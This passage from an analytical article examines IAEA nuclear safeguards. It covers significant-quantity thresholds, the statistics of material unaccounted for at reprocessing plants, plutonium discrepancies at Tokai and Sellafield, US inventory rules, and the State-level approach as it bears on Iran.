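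Cochran therefore estimated that a state with a small hidden centrifuge plant, or one that converted a declared plant, could get from low enriched uranium to weapon parts in "weeks to months", depending on the size of the plant and the machines in it, compared with the agency's estimate of 3 to 12 months. A state that diverted fresh reactor fuel soon after the annual stocktaking could then finish long before the next one. Victor Gilinsky and colleagues, who studied the weapons risks of ordinary power reactors, had pointed out that starting with this fuel saves much of the enrichment work. In Cochran's most favourable example, it saved more than 80% of the work needed when starting with natural uranium.

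Faster enrichment also weakens the case for giving low enriched uranium a larger SQ. Cochran calculated that one SQ of uranium at about 20% enrichment would yield nearly 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or about three SQs of that material. A state could therefore divert slightly less than one SQ of low enriched uranium and have enough for more than one bomb by the agency's own figures. The higher threshold is easier to defend where the remaining enrichment would be slow and conspicuous than in a country with centrifuges.

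Although the detection goal is annual, inspectors visited centrifuge plants monthly, usually for several days, by Miller's account. They also had procedures for entering the centrifuge halls with an element of surprise. From 1995 they collected particles from surfaces there and analysed them for traces of high enriched uranium. Miller wrote that this had dramatically improved confidence in the agency's ability to detect secret production at a declared plant.

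These checks work well against a state that secretly misuses a declared plant, but they don't help much if the state has a hidden plant. If a state openly takes over its declared plant and expels the inspectors, detection is immediate, so all that matters is how quickly it can enrich uranium. Concerned about the one-year goal, Larrimore proposed in 2009 to modify it for treaty members outside integrated safeguards and for states outside the treaty.

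### What a smaller quantity would cost

In the earlier example of a store with 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, halving the SQ to 4 kg raised the sample from 88 cans to 137. If the SQ were Cochran and Paine's 1 kg, half of one can's plutonium would be enough to make up an SQ, so D, the smallest number of cans affected, would be 1, and the sample would be 180.

| SQ for plutonium | Smallest number of cans affected | Cans to check for 90% detection | Share of the store |
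|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 4 | 88 | 44% |
| 4 kg | 2 | 137 | 69% |
| 1 kg | 1 | 180 | 90% |

In the last row, the inspectors would also need better instruments. They could no longer just look for empty cans, because a half-full can might be missing enough material to matter.

Inspectors who check 88 cans have a 69% chance of catching a diversion of 4 kg, and checking another 49 cans raises this to 90%. The two sides disagree about whether the extra 21 percentage points are worth over 50% more work.

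When Al Jazeera asked why the values had not changed in over four decades, Fredrik Dahl, the IAEA's head of media, replied that the agency's measures enable it to detect diversions of less than 1 SQ in time. This is a reasonable reply for countable items, provided it isn't taken to mean that the probability of detection is the same as for 1 SQ. Dahl also relied partly on the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but Sokolski pointed out that Iran had not acceded to it.

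Cochran noted that a lower SQ could also significantly change the estimated conversion times, since a given enrichment plant finishes a smaller amount sooner. An agency that adopted NPEC's quantities would then have even less time to detect a loss.

Sokolski told Al Jazeera that lower values would require more frequent inspections, which would be expensive and would meet resistance from states that already resent the current number of inspections. According to his slides, the plutonium and high enriched uranium under safeguards rose from 20 tonnes in 1984 to 420 tonnes in 2019, while the agency's verification budget rose from about $70 million to $160 million, without adjustment for inflation. Cochran wrote in 2005 that a shortage of money and resistance from member countries already kept inspections less frequent than the existing goals required. Without more money, a smaller SQ would mostly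 widen the gap between the goals and the inspections. Sokolski suggests that the agency consider charging user fees, with higher fees for the plants that are hardest to inspect, instead of relying on a United Nations formula that divides the cost among member states. The plant operators' governments would have to agree to this.

### Whether anyone has reviewed the values

The clearest sign that the agency has re-examined the weights is still Bruno Pellaud's 1994 letter, which mentions repeated reviews but doesn't give their evidence. It is hard to find a published review by the agency or its advisers that gives its data and reasoning. *Safeguards Technical Parameters*, the 2009 article in which Larrimore proposed a new goal for low enriched uranium, considered how the SQ, the detection probabilities and the timeliness goals might evolve. The suggestions he lists from it would redefine some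 types of material and reword the aim of safeguards in certain states, but none would replace 8 kg or 25 kg with a new figure. After retiring, he wrote that the agency could still adopt them.

In *Falling Behind*, Sokolski (2008) complained that a two-year internal review of safeguards procedures had not addressed the more basic question of how well the agency was accounting for nuclear material. In slides from October 2025, he again recommended updating the significant quantities, conversion times and timeliness goals. Two months later, Moore, who is less hostile to the agency, wrote that if a state could divert enough material for a weapon without detection under the current SQ, there was arguably a "hole" in the system. He thought the hole should be recognized and continually evaluated, and the values adjusted if leaving them alone became too risky.

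The technical questions are questions of fact, so a review could settle them. Specialists with access to classified information could estimate how much plutonium a particular kind of weapon requires, how long a prepared state would take to shape it, and how fast a given centrifuge plant can enrich reactor fuel. Outsiders might have to take some of the answers on trust.

Much of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Governments have to decide how capable an adversary to plan for, how small an explosion to worry about, how many days of warning they want and how much they will pay for that warning. No experiment could show whether the IAEA or the US Department of Energy, which uses a lower figure for plutonium, is planning for the wrong adversary.

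The two sides also disagree about what the goals are for. If they are only guidelines for planning, as the agency intended, a missed goal need not mean that safeguards have failed. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, another NPEC paper, Miller thought it reasonable to treat them as performance criteria for effective safeguards. By that standard, a plant where inspectors can't detect the loss of an SQ in time lacks effective safeguards, however carefully they follow the plan. Miller thought such criteria would protect the system's credibility and push states to keep accounts strict enough to deter thieves at home. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, likewise argues that the agency needs clear and transparent standards if anyone is to judge whether it is heading for a breakdown.

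Sokolski wants the agency to say so openly. He wants it to distinguish the material and plants it can safeguard from those it can only monitor, and to call for security close to military standards at the latter. Inspectors would still visit a plutonium plant, but the agency would no longer imply that they could warn of a diversion in time. According to Sokolski, some American legislators heard evidence at congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958, before the system existed, that the new agency would probably detect a military diversion only some time after it had happened.

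## How much unaccounted-for material is accepted as measurement error

Sokolski's distinction between plants that inspectors can safeguard and plants they can only monitor depends largely on how accurately an operator can measure nuclear material. Hardly any bulk facility's accounts balance exactly, so inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall they will attribute to measurement error. This limit is a second threshold, based on the quality of the accounts rather than the danger of the material, and at a large plutonium plant it is far above one significant quantity.

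### How the errors combine

An operator calculates MUF from four amounts: the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. Each amount has an error. Some errors will make MUF too high and others too low, so they partly offset each other. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of MUF is

sigma MUF = √(a² + b² + c² + d²)

where a, b, c and d are the standard deviations of the opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock. Take the plant from the earlier example, which began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 400 kg and shipped 380 kg. If the four standard deviations are 0.1, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.15 kg, sigma MUF is about 0.5 kg, although they add up to 0.9 kg. The largest errors dominate because the formula squares them. Eliminating the error in the opening stock would reduce sigma MUF by only 2%, so an operator who wants better accounts has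 to start with the receipts and shipments.

Measurement errors are often not independent. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which change from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, which stay the same over a series, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 400 batches of 20 kg, and each measurement is off by about 1%, or 0.2 kg. If the errors are random, most cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument reads 1% low every time, the total is 0.2 × 400 = 80 kg too low.

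Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error. The operator can estimate systematic error by measuring a reference sample of known content and then correct for it, but some unknown bias remains. Because MUF is a difference, a bias can also cancel if the same instrument measures the material coming in and going out. This helps little at a reprocessing plant, where the operator needs different methods to measure the incoming plutonium, which is in a highly radioactive solution of dissolved fuel, and the outgoing plutonium, which is a purified product.

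Inaccurate instruments explain only part of the gap at a bulk facility. Some powder sticks to equipment, which is called hold-up, and some plutonium ends up in sludge or in the metal tubes that held the fuel. People also copy numbers wrongly. The IAEA doesn't count such mistakes as measurement error, so sigma MUF doesn't include them.

A store of fuel assemblies has none of these excuses, so even one missing assembly needs an explanation.

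### The smallest loss an account can reveal

Inspectors test MUF by choosing an alarm line and investigating any value above it. If nobody has taken any material, MUF scatters around zero, usually in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of sigma. A value from that distribution has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645 sigma, so an alarm line set there gives a false alarm probability of 5%.

Now suppose that someone has removed an amount L. MUF scatters around L instead of zero, with the same spread. For a 95% chance that MUF ends up above the alarm line, L has to be another 1.645 sigma higher than the line. The smallest loss that the test detects with 95% probability is therefore

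L = 1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma

At a false alarm probability of 1%, which the IAEA gives as an example, the alarm threshold rises to 2.33 sigma and the smallest detectable loss rises to about 4 sigma.

At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the IAEA's expected uncertainty of 1% gives a sigma of 80 kg. With a 5% false alarm probability, the alarm line is at 132 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect from the annual account is about 264 kg, or 33 SQs. They have some chance of noticing smaller losses:

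| Plutonium missing | In SQs | Chance that the annual account raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | about 16 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

At a large reprocessing plant, the loss of one SQ raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%, so the annual account barely helps to detect it. In the store of 200 cans, inspectors who checked 88 cans had a 44% chance of discovering the loss of even a quarter of an SQ. Pellaud called the assurance from safeguards a continuum, which is true of both places, but at the plant the chance of detection hardly increases with the size of the loss when losses are small.

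To detect one SQ with 95% probability, the plant would need a sigma of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium it handles, so its measurements would have to be 33 times as accurate. Lowering the alarm line instead wouldn't work, because with a sigma of 80 kg, a line low enough to give a 95% chance of catching an 8 kg loss would also produce an alarm in 94% of the years when nothing was missing.

The severity of the problem depends on the plant's type and size. In the 1970s, the agency used operating experience to draw up expected accuracies for closing an account, and its 2022 glossary still lists them. The last column of the table below shows the amount of material at which the smallest reliably detectable loss reaches one SQ, calculated by dividing the weight of one SQ by 3.29 and by the expected accuracy.

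| Type of facility | Expected standard deviation | One SQ becomes the smallest detectable loss at |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11.4 t of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7.6 t of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 240 kg of plutonium |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

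The uranium rows are calculated for a plant that handles low enriched uranium, for which one SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235. A fuel plant could process about 190 tonnes of uranium at 4% enrichment before annual accounting could no longer detect the loss of one SQ, or 950 tonnes for five SQs. This helps explain why the agency accepted goals of up to five SQs at some of these plants.

For plutonium, the limits are very low. CNIC's *Data*, a Japanese campaigners' commentary on the country's plutonium accounts, noted that the old reprocessing plant at Tokai separated 259 kg in 2004, while the new one at Rokkasho was to separate about 3.5 tonnes in its tests alone. Tokai was close to the size at which an annual account could still work. During Rokkasho's tests, the smallest detectable loss would have been about 115 kg.

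### Miller's argument

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out this problem in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes Miller's analysis. Miller used the example of the Rokkasho plant, which was planned to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. One SQ is about 0.1% of the plutonium in that fuel, while measurement errors at reprocessing plants were around 1%, or ten times as large. Using the factor of 3.29, he estimated that the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg, or more than 30 SQs. His estimate is slightly lower than the one in the example above because it implies about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year instead of 8.

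Inspectors would raise an alarm at a measured shortfall (MUF) of about 123 kg, half the 246 kg figure. The 246 kg is the true loss that would push MUF over that threshold 95% of the time. Lyman comes close to confusing the two when he writes that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened.

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) quotes Shirley Johnson, who once headed the agency's safeguards project for Rokkasho, as putting the uncertainty at 80 kg, or ten SQs. This second common figure looks much smaller than Miller's, but it describes the same problem at one sigma, while Miller's is 3.29 sigma.

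The IAEA acknowledged that it couldn't meet the goal of one SQ at such plants, so for a time its official target was the smallest loss it could detect. It called this target the "accountancy verification goal" and derived it from the same 3.29 formula. Inspectors at a plant like Rokkasho could then have met their goal without being able to reliably detect a loss of 20 SQs. The term was absent from the 1991 inspection criteria and the 2001 glossary, but dropping it didn't make any plant's measurements more accurate. Some people saw its removal as a return to stricter standards, while Lyman suspected that the agency wanted to hide an embarrassing number.

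Lyman also argued that accounting had barely improved since Miller wrote, because the expected accuracy for reprocessing was 1% in both 1990 and 2001. The figure is still 1% in the 2022 glossary, but the agency set it in the 1970s, so the lack of change is weak evidence about today's instruments. Johnson's 2006 assessment is more useful. She considered an overall uncertainty of 0.7% to 0.8% at Rokkasho and concluded that even this would not come close to the goal of one SQ. At 0.7%, the smallest detectable loss would be about 184 kg, or 23 SQs.

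### What inspectors can add to the annual account

Defenders of safeguards reply that the operator can close the account more than once a year, so that less material passes through between stocktakings. If the 8,000 kg plant closed its account in each of 50 working weeks, 160 kg would pass through per week. An error of 1% would then be 1.6 kg, and the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 5 kg, which is less than one SQ. Miller himself showed that weekly accounts could in principle detect the abrupt loss of one SQ at a large plant.

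But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week. Operators therefore use near-real-time accountancy, in which they measure or estimate the material inside pipes and tanks while the plant is running, though less accurately. According to Kuperman and colleagues, a system at Rokkasho that does this for fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium has an uncertainty of 6%. Suppose 100 kg of plutonium is in the equipment at the start and end of the week, and 6% is the standard deviation. Each stock figure then has an error of 6 kg. Sigma for the week rises to 8.6 kg and the smallest detectable loss to 28 kg, unless the same bias affects both figures and cancels. A loss of 28 kg is three and a half SQs, but detecting it within about a week is still far better than detecting only losses of 264 kg or more a year later.

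Frequent testing also causes more false alarms. With a 5% false alarm probability each week, inspectors should expect two or three false alarms a year at a plant from which nobody took anything. To bring the chance of any false alarm in the year back to 5%, they would have to raise the weekly alarm threshold to about 3.1 sigma. Even in the favourable case, with a sigma of 1.6 kg, the smallest detectable loss would then be about 7.6 kg, just below one SQ.

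Frequent accounts are much less effective against gradual diversion. A loss of 8 kg spread evenly over 50 weeks is only 0.16 kg a week, one-tenth of sigma in the favourable case. Inspectors can add up the weekly MUFs, but each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock, so the intermediate stocks cancel and the sum is just the annual account, with the same errors in receipts and shipments. Sigma for the year is about 11 kg if those errors are purely random from week to week, but 80 kg again if they all come from one biased instrument.

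Sequential tests make better use of the series by looking for a pattern. Random errors should fall on both sides of zero, while a steady loss pushes MUF in one direction week after week, so these tests can reveal a problem long before the annual stocktaking. However, a biased instrument or powder building up in a pipe produces the same pattern. The result gives inspectors good reason to recalibrate the instruments and search the equipment, but they can't tell from the test which of the three causes is responsible. The Japanese campaigners pointed out that MUF can also stay below one SQ every year but add up to more than one over several years.

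Containment and surveillance, the agency's term for seals, cameras and similar measures, don't depend on weighing anything. Reprocessing plants put seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and some have cameras that watch the used-fuel pond and the route by which fuel enters the process. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has opened a tank, even if the amount inside is uncertain. But seals and cameras can't cover a whole plant, because it has too many pipes, valves and pumps. Inspectors also can't use them to explain an existing gap in the accounts, because a recording doesn't show whether 50 kg of plutonium went into the waste or was never in the fuel.

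Johnson therefore wanted additional checks, many of them random inspections at short notice, which would make it riskier to remove material between scheduled visits. Inspectors can also make their own measurements, calculate their own MUF and compare it with the operator's. At Rokkasho, the IAEA shares an analytical laboratory with the operator, which Lyman criticised because it makes tampering easier.

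These measures give inspectors a much better chance of detecting a diversion than the 6% in the table. But any claim that a large plant is under effective safeguards rests mostly on seals, cameras and surprise visits, whose contribution is much harder to quantify than sigma.

### Plants where plutonium seemed to be missing

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai-mura in Japan opened in 1988 to make reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium. Plutonium powder soon began sticking to the inside of its gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which staff handle the material. The state-funded operator, PNC, worked with the American laboratory at Los Alamos on a system for measuring this hold-up without dismantling anything, but the results were uncertain by about 15%. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg, so the uncertainty was more than 10 kg. Even if all the missing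 plutonium was in the gloveboxes, these measurements couldn't rule out with 95% confidence that someone had diverted an SQ.

The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public in 1994. Officials then confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 gloveboxes, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a PNC spokesman said. The company shut the plant and spent $100 million replacing old gloveboxes. In November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure and eight years after the plant opened, it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. The remaining gap was still larger than one SQ.

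Estimates of hold-up can be far off, as one was at a French plant of the same kind at Cadarache. When the plant closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, workers dismantling the plant had collected 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg.

The Tokai reprocessing plant had a larger gap, which built up over a longer time. In January 2003, the Japanese government said that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg in that time, so the shortfall was nearly 3%. The figure was a cumulative shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what the senders of the fuel declared and what the plant measured on arrival. A power company can't weigh the plutonium inside a used fuel rod, so it has to calculate how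 much the reactor produced, which adds an error before the fuel reaches the plant.

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the government reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg in April. The government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the discarded fuel tubes. Lyman objected that nobody had explained how such precise figures were possible, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. An account from the Japan Atomic Energy Commission explains some of them. The 12 kg figure came from a neutron instrument that the operator had developed with Los Alamos. Before 1994, nobody had deducted the plutonium that decayed between the fuel's departure from a power station and its measurement at the plant. Some sludge had also bypassed the input tank where the plant measured arriving plutonium, and improved analysis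 found 94 kg of plutonium in the waste tanks. The account is less clear about how uncertain these figures are.

One per cent of the roughly 7,000 kg involved is 70 kg. If that was the standard deviation, the original 206 kg was about three standard deviations and deserved an investigation, while the remaining 59 kg, more than seven SQs, was less than one and could pass as measurement error. The comparison is rough because the agency's 1% applies to a plant's own account, not to the reactor calculations. But it shows that a threshold based on measurement error can leave several SQs unexplained at a plant that has been running for 25 years.

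The investigation was slow. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples of the waste, and that in 1998 the agency told the Japanese authorities its results differed from the operator's declarations. The public explanation came five years later. The IAEA remained confident throughout that nobody had diverted any material, and its own samples give that judgement more weight than the government's assurance alone would have given it.

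At the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, the plutonium was missing because of a leak. In 2005, the operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), discovered that a pipe had failed leading to one of the two tanks where it measured incoming material. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing some 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium (about 24 SQs), had escaped inside the plant. The leak had continued for eight months before BNFL's accountants noticed an unusual shipper/receiver difference in March 2005, and they needed another month to find the cause. The plant was under the safeguards of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, which had the same detection goals as the IAEA. Kuperman and colleagues compare the delay with the one-month goal for separated plutonium. The three-month goal for irradiated material seems more appropriate, since the fuel had only just been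 dissolved, but the delay exceeded that goal too.

Four years earlier, BNFL and Euratom staff had told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" at THORP. After the leak, BNFL said its accounting system was not designed to track material so quickly. The critics understandably concluded that the earlier claim was exaggerated. A more charitable explanation is that solution escaping before it reached the measuring tank would never have entered the plant's running account, so the loss would show up only against the shippers' figures. If so, the running account could not detect losses at the point where all the plutonium came in.

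BNFL can fairly point out that its accountants noticed the loss before its safety detectors registered it, though several of the detectors were broken. No one found evidence of diversion in any of the three Japanese and British cases, and most of the plutonium turned out to be in dust, waste or spilled solution. These outcomes support the defenders' view that a large MUF is usually an operating problem, but they don't show that inspectors would have caught a diversion of the same size. If a government had taken a few SQs from these plants, the accounts would have looked much the same for months or years.

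The cases also suggest that Miller's calculation was too optimistic. He assumed that measurement error was the main obstacle, but hold-up, unmeasured waste and a broken pipe caused most of these gaps, and sigma MUF covers such causes only if someone already knows about them. Lyman wrote or co-wrote both papers that collect these cases and chose plants where accounting had gone wrong, so the cases are weak evidence of how often accounting fails.

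### American rules for an inventory difference

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's domestic rules use a multiple of the standard error. The strictest version, in eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*, applies to companies that hold at least five "formula kilograms" of weapon-usable material, a weighted total of plutonium, uranium-233 and high enriched uranium. At least every six months, the company must take stock and calculate its inventory difference (the American name for MUF) and the standard error (which corresponds to sigma MUF). It must investigate and report any difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed weight, which is 200 grams for plutonium or uranium-233 and 300 grams for the uranium-235 in high enriched uranium.

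Because of the fixed weight, a very accurate plant doesn't have to investigate a few missing grams. A third condition limits the large allowance that a plant with poor instruments would otherwise get. The company must keep the standard error below 0.1% of its active inventory, roughly the material it had to measure for the account, and must investigate and report if it fails. The IAEA similarly compares each plant's sigma MUF with the accuracy expected for its type, but its figure for plutonium fuel plants is five times as high.

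At a plant with an active inventory of 1,000 kg of plutonium and a standard error of 0.8 kg, the company would have to investigate a difference of 2.4 kg, or three standard errors. This threshold causes a false alarm only about once in 700 stocktakings, but the smallest loss it detects with 95% probability is about 4.6 standard errors, or 3.7 kg, which is less than half an SQ.

The limits are looser for less dangerous material. The rule for material of moderate strategic significance, published by FindLaw, allows a standard error of up to 0.125% and also sets the alarm threshold at three standard errors. For low enriched uranium, a rule published by FindLaw requires twice the standard error to stay below the greater of 9 kg of uranium-235 or 0.25% of the active inventory.

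Between six-monthly accounts, companies in the strictest category must also monitor each stage of the process with a test that has at least a 95% chance of detecting an abrupt loss of five formula kilograms within three working days or seven calendar days, depending on the type of material. If the estimated loss exceeds that amount, the company normally has to stop that processing and notify the commission within 24 hours. The commission can also order the company to take stock again. The IAEA had no such power over PNC, which kept its gloveboxes closed until the dispute became public.

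The strictest American rules exempt plants that reprocess used fuel, where keeping accurate accounts is hardest. Even if a reprocessing plant with an active inventory of 8,000 kg kept its standard error to 0.1%, the error would be 8 kg, and the company would not have to investigate a shortfall until it exceeded 24 kg, or three SQs.

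## The argument that no quantity should decide on its own

Inspectors can use a significant quantity (SQ), or a multiple of measurement error, to decide which shortfalls to investigate. People disagree about whether the size of a shortfall should also be enough to establish that a state has broken its agreement. Those who think no quantity should decide on its own can point to Iran. In June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities, where the physical evidence was traces of uranium. Iran also had a declared stock of high enriched uranium equal to about ten SQs, but merely holding it didn't violate the safeguards agreement.

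### Violations have no minimum size

The IAEA sets no minimum amount for non-compliance, and the obligations of a treaty member without nuclear weapons cover all its peaceful nuclear material. A state must ask the agency to exempt small amounts, which can be material up to specified limits or gram quantities in the sensing parts of instruments. It must bring exempted material back under safeguards before processing it or storing it with safeguarded material. A government that hides a few grams of plutonium has therefore broken its agreement, even if the agency would have exempted them on request.

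The form of the material can matter more than its weight. Most accounting procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Before that stage, a state mainly has to report exports and imports. The ore concentrate missing in Libya may not have been that pure, so Libya may have had fewer duties over the 2.5 tons than it would have had over a few grams of plutonium.

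In *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, Bytchkov and Carlson separate the purpose of a safeguards agreement from the technical objective of inspections. They find the purpose in paragraph 2 of the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. The technical objective is the timely detection described in paragraph 28, which the IAEA narrowed to one SQ from a single facility. Before 1991 the agency didn't clearly distinguish the two, which made it easy to think that a diversion below one SQ hardly counted. Under the distinction, inspection procedures are designed to find a loss of one SQ, but a smaller diversion is still a violation.

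Paragraph 19 also lets the Board act when it finds that the agency can't verify that there has been no diversion, so nobody has to prove that material is missing. This puts pressure on a state that keeps inspectors out, because it can't benefit from the resulting lack of evidence.

Paragraph 19 doesn't specify an amount either, and it would be hard to apply mechanically. At a large reprocessing plant, annual accounting alone can't exclude the loss of 30 SQs. If that were enough to trigger paragraph 19, the Board would have to consider action against the plant's owner every year. The agency also relies on seals, cameras and surprise visits, and somebody has to judge whether the combined evidence is good enough.

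The Board, made up of 35 governments, makes that judgement. Under the IAEA's Statute, once the Board finds non-compliance, it "shall" report the matter to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. As ABP Live's opinion article *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out, the Board still has considerable discretion over when a violation is serious enough to report, and evidently over how long it can wait.

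### The same problem in company accounts

Financial auditors also work with a materiality threshold, the size above which an error would matter to someone relying on the accounts. They use it to decide how many transactions to examine, much as inspectors use the SQ to decide how many cans to check.

Suppose an auditor sets the threshold for a large company at $4 million and finds a $50,000 consulting fee that was really a bribe. The amount is trivial, but the payment is illegal, somebody falsified the records to hide it, and the managers who approved it may have approved others. An accidental error of the same size would need only a correction. An error of a few hundred thousand dollars is also below the threshold, but it can matter a great deal if it turns a small loss into a small profit.

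Auditors can also add up errors from different departments, because several small ones may together exceed the threshold. The IAEA's facility goals, by contrast, don't cover a state that takes less than an SQ from each of several sites.

The comparison with auditing has limits. An auditor's threshold normally depends on the size of the company, while an SQ of plutonium is 8 kg whether the state holds 10 kg or 10 tonnes. This makes sense because 8 kg is equally dangerous in both cases. If a company won't let auditors check its accounts, they can refuse to approve them, and investors and lenders will usually react. The IAEA can refuse to give an assurance, but it then depends on governments that may disagree about what to do.

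### How the agency kept the number and changed its role

The discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in 1991 exposed the weakness of a system focused on declared material. Inspectors could account for every kilogram at a declared facility while the state worked on a bomb somewhere else. In response, the agency developed the State-level concept over the next two decades, under which it plans inspections for a country as a whole. It first used the term in its report for 2004, and since 2014 it has designed all new plans for individual states this way.

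Analysts begin with acquisition path analysis, which lists the technically plausible ways a state could obtain material suitable for a weapon, given the plants and skills it has. A country with an enrichment plant, for example, might misuse it or divert declared uranium to a hidden one. Analysts then set technical objectives, such as detecting the diversion or finding the hidden plant, and prioritize the most important.

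Each objective can have a performance target, such as a required detection probability, which determines how often inspectors visit and how much they check. The agency schedules this work in an annual plan and can revise the plan during the year if something new turns up.

Every acquisition path still ends with one SQ of metal, but varying the required probability can change the inspections just as much as a new SQ would. Take again the store of 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium:

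| Target for detecting the loss of one SQ | Cans to check | Loss that these checks would detect with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88 | 8 kg (1 SQ) |
| 50% | 32 | 26 kg (about 3 SQs) |
| 20% | 11 | 74 kg (about 9 SQs) |

An agency that lowers its detection target from 90% to 50% does about as much checking as one that keeps the target at 90% and raises the SQ to 26 kg. Governments would surely notice if the agency more than tripled the SQ for one country, but they are less likely to notice a lower target in a confidential plan.

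The agency can justify a lower target if it has other chances to catch the state. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a diversion of used fuel, a 40% chance of detecting the secret reprocessing that follows and a 20% chance of detecting the conversion to metal. If these chances are independent, the probability of detecting at least one step is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8), or 76%. But they may not be independent, since a government good at hiding one step may be good at hiding the others. Detection at the last step may also come too late for anyone to respond.

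Under the older system, the agency drew a conclusion for each material balance area, mainly by checking whether the accounts were correct. For a state with an additional protocol, it can now draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no indications of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material and activities anywhere in the country. Satellite images, particles collected from a wall and a purchase of unusual equipment can count as indications, but none can be expressed in SQs.

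Bytchkov and Carlson explain that the older and newer systems both assume that a state that breaks its agreement will leave signs inspectors should be able to detect, so if inspectors find none, the agency may conclude that the state is complying. This inference is sound only if inspectors are able to look. The agency's current definition of an anomaly therefore includes conditions that prevent it from drawing a conclusion, even if no material appears to be missing.

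### Whether judgement lets in bias

One objection is that flexible targets make it easier to treat friendly countries gently and unfriendly ones harshly. Under uniform criteria, a government could compare the inspections at its plant with those at a similar plant abroad and complain if its own were stricter. When each country has its own plan, the agency can explain almost any difference by citing local circumstances.

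The IAEA replies that it may consider only six factors, including the type of safeguards agreement, the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting system and its cooperation with inspectors. It says that these factors are based on facts and that it assesses them objectively. Acquisition path analysis covers only what a state could technically do and excludes judgements about its intentions. The agency also says that the State-level concept gives it no new rights and places no new obligations on states.

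This is a good answer for some of the factors. Anyone can check whether a state has an additional protocol or a reprocessing plant. Cooperation is harder to assess, because one official may see a late report as obstruction and another may blame a staff shortage. The agency consults the state about its plan, but the plan is an internal document, so other governments can't easily tell whether they are treated equally. Publishing the targets would let them compare, but it would also show every government where the agency's inspectors look least.

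Uniform criteria are also biased, because inspectors who follow them go mostly to countries with large amounts of declared material, however open those countries are. A state with little declared material and a secret programme gets less attention, which proved to be a serious mistake in Iraq.

Russia, China and Iran made a similar complaint about the Board in September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), they said that its decision to report Iran had no legal basis and risked politicising "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". They have a point about the politics, since governments vote on the Board and the United States, which backed the resolution, had bombed the sites in question. But a purely technical decision would have required a rule for measuring Iran's conduct, and no measurement can determine whether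 a military attack excuses a state from showing inspectors where its uranium is.

### Iran's undeclared sites

The June 2025 finding against Iran concerned uranium traces at places it had never declared, which the IAEA had investigated for years. In November 2024, the agency's Board had asked the director general, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment of the "possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material" and of Iran's cooperation, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025).

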